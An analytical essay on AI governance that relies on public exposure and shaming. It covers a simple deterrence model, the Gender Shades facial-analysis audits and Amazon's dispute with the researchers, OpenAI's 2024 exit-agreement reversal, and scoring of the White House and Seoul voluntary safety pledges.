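# AI governance that relies on embarrassment, and why it fails against actors who accept being caught

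## How exposure is supposed to change conduct

Much of the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) relies on exposure mechanisms, which work mainly by making conduct public, rather than on fines, licences or courts. Companies make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires them to make or keep. Many also publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Watchdogs, outside bodies with no power to punish, monitor the companies and publish grades and reports. Researchers keep incident databases, which collect reports of harm or near-harm from a technology. Some of these mechanisms only publish facts, while others involve naming and shaming, which means publicly identifying an actor and condemning what it did in order to change its conduct or that of others.

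The approach is older than AI. Tax agencies publish lists of debtors, inspectors post hygiene grades on restaurant doors, and environmental regulators publish what factories emit. These practices all rest on the assumption that transparency leads to accountability. Fox (2007), in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, questioned that assumption because exposure relies on shame, and "the shameless may not be vulnerable to public exposure". In a later essay, *Rethinking what counts as accountability*, Fox examines reforms that rely on information and looks for the steps where the causal chain breaks.

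### The chain and where it breaks

Exposure changes an actor's conduct only if several conditions hold at once. People must know the standard, and somebody must detect a breach and attribute it to the right actor. The news must spread to an audience, meaning any group that learns of the conduct and could reward or punish the actor for it. That audience must care, and the actor must face a consequence it wants to avoid. *Shaming and Compliance*, Judith van Erp's review of research on publicity as a tool of regulation, describes a shorter chain: naming (someone detects, attributes and discloses the offence), blaming (the information reaches an audience), shaming (the audience condemns or shuns the offender) and then compliance. Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

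A standard does little if the audience does not share it. Portugal and New Zealand seem to have collected more tax after they began to publish debtors' names, though the evidence is anecdotal. Greece also publishes names but saw no such improvement, which scholars attribute to low tax morale among the population. Voluntary commitments can also fail because they are too loose for anyone to demonstrate a breach, or because the company that wrote them can rewrite them.

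Detection is harder for AI than for restaurants, because much of the relevant conduct happens inside the company. Freedman (2026), in a commentary for Fortune, complained that when an advanced model behaves dangerously, the public has to hope the company will disclose it. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to filings by the companies involved with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents in those filings, or 1.7 per cent. A company may also admit a failure elsewhere, such as on a blog or to a reporter.

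Openness about models has also declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose about their models, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The indicators changed between the two editions, so the drop is not a precise measure of new secrecy. But some of it is real. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

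Facts on a public website can go unread. The US Toxics Release Inventory, which makes firms' pollution public, began amid heavy press coverage, and toxic emissions halved within ten years. Then the volume of data grew, attention dropped and the improvement levelled off. Van Erp cites a later study in which plants whose emissions appeared in a newspaper cut them by 29 per cent more than plants that got no coverage. Consumers in that study did not act on the information, so the plants were apparently reacting to the threat of a bad reputation rather than to lost sales.

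Some audiences learn of misconduct and do not mind. Van Erp lists tobacco, weapons, pornography, gambling and offshore tax avoidance as industries whose public reputation is already poor and whose direct stakeholders are content as long as the profits continue. Several studies found that share prices fall after accounting fraud but not after environmental offences or human rights violations, which harm people other than investors.

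Company filings are similarly selective about AI. A US-listed company must disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would think it important, so its filings roughly show where it expects to be harmed. Allmendinger and colleagues found the relevant type of risk in the filings for 67 per cent of system failures, the incidents in which a system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. For harms to society at large, the figure was 2 per cent. In one of the missing cases, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. The figures for discrimination and privacy, where an identifiable person can complain, sue or leave, fell in between. The missing harms may have cost companies nothing, or companies may have left out costly ones. The data can't settle which, but the contrast with discrimination and privacy suggests the first.

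Even an audience that disapproves may do the actor very little harm. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of publicly reported failures of chatbots and similar applications, classes almost 90 per cent of them as damaging to the reputation of the organisation that deployed the system. The organisation faced severe consequences in only about a fifth of those cases, and this often meant taking the system offline. Failures that nobody reported are not in the collection, so the true share is presumably lower. How much a firm loses also depends on its existing reputation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites an older finding by Rhee and Haunschild that highly reputed firms suffer larger market penalties per incident, and a company with a poor reputation would then have less to fear from the next report. Penalties can also fall on other firms. After Volkswagen's emissions scandal of 2015, other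 German carmakers lost an estimated 23.5 per cent of annual US sales, even after counting buyers who switched to them from Volkswagen.

Reputational pressure may mostly deter AI companies from performing very badly. In the transparency index, the five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little reason to earn a high one, though this is a guess about motive based on scores. The pressure also doesn't prevent low scores at every company, since xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

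### Embarrassment, penalties and warnings

People often confuse three effects of exposure. The first is embarrassment, the discomfort that people in an organisation or government feel when a breach becomes known. The second is the reputational penalty, a loss that others impose after exposure, such as lost customers, staff, investors, allies or votes. Exposure also gives third parties information they can use to protect themselves. Hygiene grades on restaurant doors have all three effects. Van Erp cites a study of food businesses in Berlin in which compliance was higher where owners expected a bad grade to hurt sales, and also where a bad grade embarrassed them. Diners who see a bad grade can also eat elsewhere, whether or not the owner is embarrassed.

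Embarrassment can change conduct even when it causes little financial loss. In *Impact of Publicity on Corporate Offenders*, Fisse and Braithwaite (1983) drew mainly on interviews at 17 transnational corporations that had gone through publicity crises. Only a few had suffered financially, but executives described lost prestige, low morale, distraction from their work and humiliation in the witness box. Every case produced some worthwhile reform, although many companies made piecemeal changes, and only five cases ended in criminal convictions. Although these are largely the accounts of executives, who have reason to describe themselves as people with a conscience, the reforms did happen.

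In *Branding Corporate Criminals*, Thomas and Diamantis (2024) suggest that exposure works because managers identify with the moral standing of the firms they run, and so feel the firm's disgrace as partly their own. They think a fine doesn't convey this disgrace, so they want courts to make convicted corporations display a mark of the conviction beside their names. In a study of Australian nursing homes that van Erp describes, the prospect of a media scandal deterred managers only insofar as bad press mattered to their professional peers, families, neighbours and friends. Even very bad press is therefore unlikely to embarrass a manager whose friends admire the conduct.

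Warnings need no cooperation from the actor at all. In 2007 researchers published a meta-analysis linking the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to cardiovascular risk, and the US Food and Drug Administration put a boxed warning on it. The drug's share of prescriptions within its class in the US Medicaid programme then fell from 56 to 19 per cent in the Northeast and from 49 to 23 per cent in the Midwest, by the calculation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, while use of a rival drug rose. Nobody at the manufacturer had to feel anything. (The lost sales were also a penalty, of course. A customer who leaves out of prudence costs a company as much as one who leaves in disgust.)

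### When shaming has improved compliance

Theorists give two reasons why shaming might make people follow the rules. It may deter them, because they fear disapproval and exclusion. It may also educate them, because a community that condemns an act reminds its members what it considers right. Van Erp finds some support for both effects, but much less direct evidence on the second, and less research overall than the popularity of shaming would suggest.

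The clearest evidence on deterrence comes from tax. In 2013 Slovenia published its first list of businesses and self-employed people who owed more than 5,000 euros in tax, and 42 per cent of the population visited the website that day. Taxpayers had cut their debts by 8.5 per cent before the list appeared, with the largest improvement in industries that sell to consumers. The effect faded after publication, and 96 per cent of the businesses on the first list were also on the second. Taxpayers responded to the threat of exposure but hardly at all to exposure itself, though some of those who stayed on the list may have been unable to pay.

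An experiment in three US states points the same way. Researchers wrote to people with tax debts and told some of them that their neighbours would receive a list naming them unless they paid. The threat worked on people who owed up to 2,500 dollars and had no effect on those who owed more. People would perhaps pay a few hundred dollars to avoid embarrassment in front of their neighbours, but they are unlikely to pay 150,000 for the same reason.

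Sensitivity to shame also varies from person to person. In a survey of US college students, the prospect of shame and guilt deterred violations of campus alcohol rules, but only among students already prone to those feelings. Harsh treatment may backfire. Australian taxpayers who felt stigmatised by the tax authority were more likely to report evading tax afterwards than those it had treated with respect. This is a correlation, but it fits the criminologist John Braithwaite's advice to condemn the offence while giving the offender a way to regain acceptance. When Brazil blacklisted districts with high deforestation, clearing fell by an estimated 13 to 36 per cent, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to shame, because landowners in those districts also faced more paperwork for licences and attracted more help from international organisations.

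Van Erp concludes that shaming is a risky tool for regulators because its effects are hard to predict. It can cripple a firm so badly that the firm cannot afford the repairs, or harm the innocent when the information is wrong. Yadin, in *Should Regulators Shame Companies into Compliance?*, is more hopeful, but asks regulators to first decide which community should do the shaming and find out what the firm's reputation is sensitive to. Van Erp cites the writer Jennifer Jacquet, who would reserve shaming for powerful actors that the law reaches badly, since it may be the only tool available. Much AI governance is in that position. But Jacquet's advice fits awkwardly with the research, which has found effects only among actors who are sensitive to shame, because power may be one reason an actor is insensitive to it.

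### A simple model

A small model helps to keep the pieces apart. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it leaves a great deal out. An actor breaks the rule if

**b > p(s + L − g)**

where b is the benefit of the breach, p the chance of exposure, s the embarrassment felt inside the organisation, L the penalties that audiences impose, and g the gain from defiance: the attention, support or bargaining power an actor wins by refusing to apologise. The bracket is the net cost of exposure when it happens. Multiplying by p gives the cost the actor should expect beforehand. In all three examples below, b is 10.

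| Actor | s | L | g | Net cost if exposed | Expected cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has much to lose | 5 | 20 | 0 | 25 | 12.5 at p = 0.5 | Complies |
| Unembarrassed, mild penalties | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 at most | Breaks the rule |
| Gains from defiance | 0 | 4 | 6 | −2 | Zero or below | Breaks the rule, and prefers exposure |

Watchdogs and incident databases mostly raise p, the probability of exposure. This is worth funding for the actor with much to lose, who is deterred once p reaches 0.4. Monitoring alone cannot deter the unembarrassed actor facing mild penalties, because even certain exposure means a loss of 8 against a benefit of 10. Better monitoring makes a breach more attractive to the actor that gains from defiance, since the breach is worth 10 if undetected and 12 if exposed. Deterring that actor would take penalties of at least 16 if exposure were certain, or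 26 if p were 0.5.

Exposure can still deter an actor that feels no embarrassment. If s is zero for the actor with much to lose and the penalties stay at 20, the chance of exposure needed to deter it rises only from 0.4 to 0.5. Exposure fails when an actor feels no embarrassment and also faces weak penalties or gains something real from defiance.

Thomas and Diamantis doubt that many companies can profit from a bad name, because companies depend on more than their customers. After a newspaper column in 2020 accused Pornhub of hosting videos of sexual exploitation, card companies threatened to stop processing its payments and the site removed 80 per cent of its content. Gab, a social network friendly to extremists, lost its domain registrar, web host and payment processor after a user announced a massacre there in 2018. Estimates of its users dropped from millions to tens of thousands, though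 it recovered somewhat in 2021 when a competitor got into similar trouble. Van Erp, however, cites research in which misconduct by Wall Street investment banks attracted clients, who took it as a sign of boldness. An actor is therefore most likely to gain from a bad name when the people who pay it like what its critics dislike, and no supplier or payment firm objects.

In practice, the terms are linked. A campaign that raises p may also raise g by giving the actor a larger audience. Such campaigns can cause backlash, which is resistance to criticism that strengthens the criticised conduct or support for the actor. Researchers have studied backlash most closely in governments accused of human rights abuses. The model also covers only the actor's decision, so it leaves out what third parties do to protect themselves.

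### Responses to exposure

A shameless actor, once exposed, openly accepts being caught and neither hides nor corrects the conduct. The term describes a response in a given case, not the actor's character, since the same company may apologise for one breach and shrug off another. Several other responses look similar but call for different remedies.

An actor that hides its conduct is trying to lower its chance of being exposed, which suggests that it expects exposure to hurt, so better detection should influence it. *Stigmatisation in international relations*, a study of Russia and the West, includes this kind of evasion among the ways states cope with a bad reputation. Van Erp describes a similar practice among firms, ceremonial compliance, in which a firm makes visible changes to deflect attention but carries on much as before.

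Other actors quietly rewrite the promise, which disrupts the chain at its start because there is no longer a breach to report. Voluntary commitments are especially easy to rewrite, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a trend in that direction. To expose the change, a critic must have kept the old text and persuade an audience that the change itself was wrong, which is harder than showing that a promise was broken.

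For an actor that treats the penalty as a cost, L is real but smaller than b. It may pay, settle and even apologise. Thomas and Diamantis think most corporations see criminal fines as a cost, and companies that weigh fines against revenue will do the same with bad publicity if they can put a price on it. A larger penalty should deter such an actor, whether or not it feels ashamed.

An actor that sincerely rejects the standard is the hardest to tell apart from a shameless one, because both admit the conduct and refuse to change. In *Stigma Management in International Relations* (2014), Rebecca Adler-Nissen distinguishes states that accept the stigma and try to overcome it, as Germany did, from those that deny being deviant, as Austria did, and those that turn the stigma into a badge of pride, as Cuba did. Cuba cast its critics as the wrongdoers, and Adler-Nissen warns that when states disagree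 about what conduct is normal, trying to stigmatise one of them can make the accusers look like the transgressors. Companies can also turn stigma back on their accusers. *Counter-Stigmatization in the Digital Age* (2026) follows a sex-technology start-up that did so through digital media after a trade show rescinded the start-up's innovation award.

An actor can pretend to object to a standard on principle, and outsiders cannot observe its motives directly. Perhaps the best test is whether it follows a different standard even when doing so is against its interests. An actor that does is open to argument and may even be right. A merely shameless actor need not dispute the standard. It can admit that it broke its promise and challenge others to do something about it.

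### Condemning an actor that will not be moved

In *Performative Shaming and the Critique of Shame*, the philosopher Allison (2024) argues that condemning a target can have a point even if the target feels nothing and loses nothing. Allison distinguishes directed shaming, which aims to make the target feel ashamed and fails if the target does not, from performative shaming. Performative shaming requires only that the speaker conveys that the target has violated a social norm, and that acts of that sort characteristically reinforce social norms.

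Allison's main example comes from Malcolm X's autobiography. A panellist at an American university denounces Malcolm X in front of an audience as a divisive demagogue, knowing that he will be unmoved. The shaming still succeeds because the audience learns what the American establishment will do to anyone who joins him, and the target's apparent shamelessness may even help. The norm it defends is a bad one, and Allison notes that shaming is not justified just because it works. Public criticism can also spread knowledge of what a norm is, what it requires in a particular situation and when someone has broken it. By this reasoning, a report on an AI company could still do some good even if the company ignores it, provided that rivals, regulators and job applicants come away with a firmer idea of what they should expect.

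There is evidence that exposure can influence people other than its target. The Slovenian tax list had a substantial effect on businesses that wanted to stay off it, though almost none on those it named. Van Erp also reports that press releases about workplace-safety violations in the United States improved compliance at nearby firms. But the bystanders in these cases had reason to fear exposure, because consumers might recognise their names or unionised workers could make trouble. If every firm in an industry is as insensitive to exposure as the one exposed, the example will not deter the others.

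A further difficulty arises when an exposed actor goes on to prosper. The audience learns that the standard exists but also that breaking it has few consequences, and it may well remember the second lesson better. The panellist's message, by contrast, carried weight because the people behind it could make life unpleasant for Malcolm X's followers. *When Stigmatization Fails* makes a related argument about Russia after the annexation of Crimea in 2014. Much of international society condemned and sanctioned Russia, but the norm of territorial integrity was no stronger afterwards, as the full invasion of 2022 demonstrated. The article attributes this mainly to an audience that was hard to assemble and keep committed and to penalties that were too light, and partly to Russia's efforts to turn the stigma back on its accusers.

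Naming the offender may make shaming less persuasive. Katja Grace (2024) writes in *Shaming with and without naming* that public shaming can make people fear the same treatment or convince them that the act is wrong. Grace suspects that naming a target produces more fear and less agreement, because listeners can take the target's side. Steven Byrnes, commenting on the essay, suggests more cynically that listeners who already like the accused will find reasons why the act was fine, and some may end up thinking better of the act itself. This is speculation, as Grace acknowledges. The effect would matter most for famous companies and founders with devoted followings, who cannot usefully be criticised without being named.

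Allison allows that shaming can fail. If vegan activists shout "Shame!" at a butcher's customers and nobody outside the group takes up their norm, the shaming has failed to widen support for the norm, though it may have strengthened the activists' own convictions. Much the same is true of a watchdog whose reports persuade only its existing readers.

These objections weaken the claim that exposure upholds the standard more than the claim that it informs others. Another commenter on Grace's essay points out that a damaged reputation warns people whom not to trust, even if the wrongdoer never changes and the listeners hold no view on the norm. The listeners still need some way to act on the warning. Doctors who read about rosiglitazone could prescribe another drug, but the Turkish news outlets that lost most of their search traffic had no comparable substitute for Google.

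## Two cases in which exposure worked: facial analysis and OpenAI's exit agreements

Developers who buy facial-analysis software can choose among suppliers. In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, all sold online services that guessed a person's gender and other traits from a photograph of their face. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had earlier found that a face-tracking program worked on her lighter-skinned colleagues but detected her own face consistently only when she put on a white mask. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the three services and named the companies in the published results.

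### The audit and its follow-up

The usual collections of test photographs contained so few dark-skinned women that they could hardly have revealed the problem. Such women made up 4.4 per cent of one US government set. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their populations are towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Most of the sitters face the camera in decent light, so any service that failed on these portraits would probably do worse on ordinary snapshots.

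A dermatologist graded each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker, then split each half by gender. This gave four groups, each with between 21 and 30 per cent of the faces. The error rate for a group is the share of its faces that a service assigned to the wrong gender. (The paper calls this one minus the positive predictive value, which normally means something slightly different, but its figures fit the plain definition.)

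Error rates differed greatly when the results were split by both skin and gender. IBM's service was right about 88 per cent of all the faces but wrong about more than a third of the darker-skinned women, where random guessing would be wrong about half the time. For lighter-skinned men, no company's error rate exceeded 0.8 per cent. Photo quality doesn't seem to explain the gap. The South African portraits were consistently good and included both lighter and darker faces, and every mistake Microsoft's service made on them was about a darker-skinned woman.

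The auditors sent the three companies the paper on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed, and the New York Times reported the results on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version of its service 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and a small firm called Kairos.

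| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

### How far the audit caused the repairs

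Comparing the named companies with Amazon and Kairos doesn't prove that naming made the difference. In August 2018 Amazon and Kairos made about as many mistakes on darker-skinned women as the named companies had made the year before, but nobody had run the test on either of them in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for these women had then been 50 per cent, it would have fallen by about as many points as Microsoft's did. The two groups also differed in other ways. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because it was selling face recognition to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so neither was chosen at random.

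IBM's timing raises a further doubt. When the audit came out, Ruchir Puri of IBM said that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model was not specifically a response to the paper (MIT Media Lab, *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*). If so, the work began months before the auditors contacted IBM. An executive has an obvious reason to say this, but it may have been true.

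But IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. All three companies improved most on darker-skinned women, the group with the worst results in the audit, although that group also had the most room for improvement. Naming several competitors at once probably helped. Customers could see that Microsoft's service made fewer mistakes than IBM's, and a company that did nothing would have looked worse as soon as a rival released its update. The evidence is too limited for a firm conclusion, but the most likely reading is that publicity sped up the repairs and directed them at the right group, and that some of the work would have happened anyway.

 

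The improvement may also have been narrower than the table suggests, because companies can tune a product to do well on a famous test without solving the whole problem. The auditors had not shared their photographs, but the paper explained how to build a similar set, and IBM did. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) describes a later test of Amazon's and Microsoft's services on MORPH, a different collection of photographs. Both were still least accurate on African-American women.

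The companies that Buolamwini and Gebru named probably cared most about the opinions of software developers, who could switch suppliers, and of other researchers in the field. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the publicity led to conversations with staff at many companies. At some, junior employees had noticed signs of bias, but their superiors had not made it a priority. The head of quality assurance at one company regretted not testing darker faces, but the company had been able to sell the product without that extra work. A newspaper story presumably made it easier for such people to persuade their companies to address the bias.

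Fixing the fault took some months of work and more varied training data, a small effort by the standards of these companies. It also left them with a better product, since overall error fell too. Microsoft advertised that it had cut error rates for darker-skinned men and women by up to 20 times. In the terms of the earlier model, the companies gained little by leaving the fault alone, so even a modest penalty could outweigh that benefit. Some of the burden fell on other people, however. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reports that IBM's contact with Buolamwini informed a new database of a million face images. IBM took the images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset.

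None of the companies had broken an explicit promise. They had published no accuracy figures for gender on the standard tests, and Megvii's terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. But they were selling a service that was supposed to work on faces, and none of them argued that failing on a fifth or a third of darker-skinned women was acceptable.

### Amazon's dispute with the researchers

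Amazon did not argue that either. It accepted the standard and denied having fallen short of it. The follow-up audit became public in late January 2019, and a day later Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, published a rebuttal by Matt Wood, its general manager of artificial intelligence. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Wood made several objections to the test of Rekognition, Amazon's service:

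- The researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender. Police use facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person and relies on different technology.
- They had not said what confidence threshold they used. Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each answer, and Amazon advised police to ignore matches that scored below 99 per cent.
- They had used an old version, which Amazon had improved in November 2018.
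- Amazon's own test of the new version, on 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups, had found no significant difference in accuracy on gender.

The first objection is correct in that the two tasks are different. ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019), from a technology think tank in Washington, made the same complaint about news coverage that conflated them. Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias. Later in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms and found that, when checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones. That makes the researchers' worry about recognition look reasonable, but it isn't evidence about Rekognition in particular, which Wood had said could not be downloaded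 for outside testing.

Confidence thresholds do make a large difference to error rates. The follow-up audit found an error rate of 17 per cent for darker-skinned women, but IBM reported 3.5 per cent on its copy of the benchmark because it counted only answers with at least 99 per cent confidence. Yet Amazon's advice on thresholds protects people only if customers follow it. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* cites a sheriff's office in Washington County that used Rekognition and told reporters it neither set nor used a threshold.

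The objection about the old version is weaker, because the researchers had tested what Amazon was selling at the time. Amazon's own results may well have been accurate, but outsiders had no independent evidence for them. Buolamwini also testified that Wood and Michael Punke, Amazon's head of global public policy, had made false claims, including that the researchers' method was unavailable. The method had been public since 2017, and researchers at IBM and Microsoft had followed it closely enough to produce comparable data.

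More than 70 researchers then signed an open letter defending the audit. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* lists signatories from several of Amazon's competitors, as well as Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. The signatories wrote that Amazon had "misrepresented the technical details" of the work. They also asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police until there were laws to prevent misuse, according to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*.

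That request helps explain why Amazon fought when IBM and Microsoft had not. Fixing a gender classifier was cheap, and Amazon said it had already improved its own. Giving up police customers meant losing business, and more training data would not satisfy critics who objected to police surveillance even when the software was accurate. In May 2019, Buolamwini told another House committee that shareholders, employees and civil rights groups were among those who had objected to sales to police. San Francisco had just banned city agencies from using face recognition, but Amazon kept selling its software to police elsewhere.

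It stopped in June 2020, during the nationwide protests over racism and policing in the United States. IBM left the face-recognition market altogether that month, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law, and Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use. The audits had given campaigners and legislators evidence to cite, and a letter from Amazon's shareholders did cite Gender Shades. But 17 months of criticism from experts had not been enough, and it took a much larger audience to change Amazon's policy. (Clearview AI, which also sells face recognition to police, responded to its critics quite differently.)

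On 18 May 2021 Amazon extended the pause "until further notice". S.T.O.P., a group that campaigns against surveillance, welcomed this as a victory in its *Open Letter to Amazon* but pointed out that it fell short of a ban. The extension left Amazon free to resume sales without breaking any promise. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer distributes the parliamentary photographs used in the original audit because European privacy law protects many of them, according to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. It has released the services' original answers instead, so researchers can still check the 2018 calculations.

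### OpenAI's exit agreements

Anyone with an account could test a face-analysis service. OpenAI's exit terms were much harder to discover because the agreement that departing employees signed prohibited them from even acknowledging that it existed.

Outsiders had noticed that some researchers were leaving OpenAI without explaining why. *OpenAI Exodus*, an essay on the departures of safety researchers in early 2024, mentions that William Saunders answered "no comment" when asked why he had quit. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left in April after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, and expected this to cost him equity that made up 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

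On 17 May 2024 Vox (2024) published an article by Kelsey Piper, who had seen the exit agreement. The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for life. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources understood this to be a change of policy. Asked whether it was, a spokesperson said only that the statement "reflects reality".

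The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman took responsibility and called it "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai". He also said that he had not known about the provision and that the company was already changing its paperwork. Within days, more documents emerged that gave the company broad powers over employees' equity, and some had Altman's signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but they made his claim of ignorance harder to believe.

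On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company released most of them from their promise not to criticise it, and told them it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. So Kokotajlo's equity should have been safe after all.

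The evidence that exposure caused a reversal is stronger for OpenAI than for the facial-analysis companies. Even if OpenAI was already rewriting its forms for future leavers, it did not tell former employees they were free to speak until after the story ran, and then it did so within a week. Altman's professed embarrassment is weaker evidence, because a chief executive in his position would be wise to express it whether or not he felt it.

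The audience that mattered most was OpenAI's own workforce. Equity was a large part of what employees had to lose, and everyone who held some could imagine leaving and receiving the same papers. Bloomberg reports that employees raised concerns after the Vox article, and that OpenAI notified both current and former staff of the change. Researchers considering a job offer also had reason to care whether the company might later threaten to take back their pay. OpenAI had little to gain from defending the clause, since it is hard to see who would have admired it for doing so.

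Fixing the exit agreements cost OpenAI very little money, because by its own account it had never cancelled any equity. It did give up the power to keep former employees quiet, which had some value while its safety researchers were leaving. But the threat to cancel equity had worked largely because few people knew about it. Once it was public, carrying it out against a critic would have created another news story.

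The clause also contradicted how OpenAI presented itself. The company said it was developing AI for the benefit of humanity, so it could not easily explain why people who had worked on the dangers should risk their savings by discussing them. Altman didn't try to justify this, and he in effect accepted the critics' standard when he wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop".

OpenAI has faced other allegations since, including some under SB 53, a California AI safety law, but the threat to vested equity ended with the message of 23 May 2024. The release may not have reached everyone. A reader commenting on *OpenAI Fallout*, an essay about the affair, pointed out that the reports did not say all former employees had received the message, and suggested that prominent safety researchers might have been left out. The reporting contains no evidence that they were, but anyone still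 bound by the agreement would have been unable to say so.

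## The White House and Seoul pledges

An explicit promise should make exposure easier, because critics can hold a company to its own words. AI companies have made two large sets of promises. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes the first, the voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the White House on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the second set of promises to the British and South Korean governments.

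### What the companies promised

The three-page White House document contains eight commitments. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous faults (red-teaming) and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would guard their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. They would also reward outsiders who report faults, label audio and images made by AI, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

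The July 2023 version of the White House pledges covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it exempted every existing product. The September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

The document set no penalty for breaches and appointed nobody to monitor compliance. Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything. The Biden administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities" and promised decisive but unspecified action to keep Americans safe. The commitments outlasted that administration, but the officials who had promised to remind the companies left office.

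Outsiders therefore had to ask the companies about their progress. MIT Technology Review wrote to the seven original signatories a year after they signed, and all but Inflection replied. The Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, later published emails that include a request to Amazon's press office for a statement on the company's progress.

The Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, is more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. In it, the company had to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model reached that level. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model. Companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where openness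 would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

The Seoul pledges also carried no penalty. Four developers had already agreed in 2023 to let the British government test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so. Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry about this and whether voluntary commitments were enough, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

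### Scoring the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on the White House pledges. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the excerpt described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

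| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report faults | 2 | 34% |
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83 per cent, and Apple came last with four, or 13 per cent. The 16 companies earned 256 of the 480 points, an average of 53 per cent. All of them earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps to advertise the models, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

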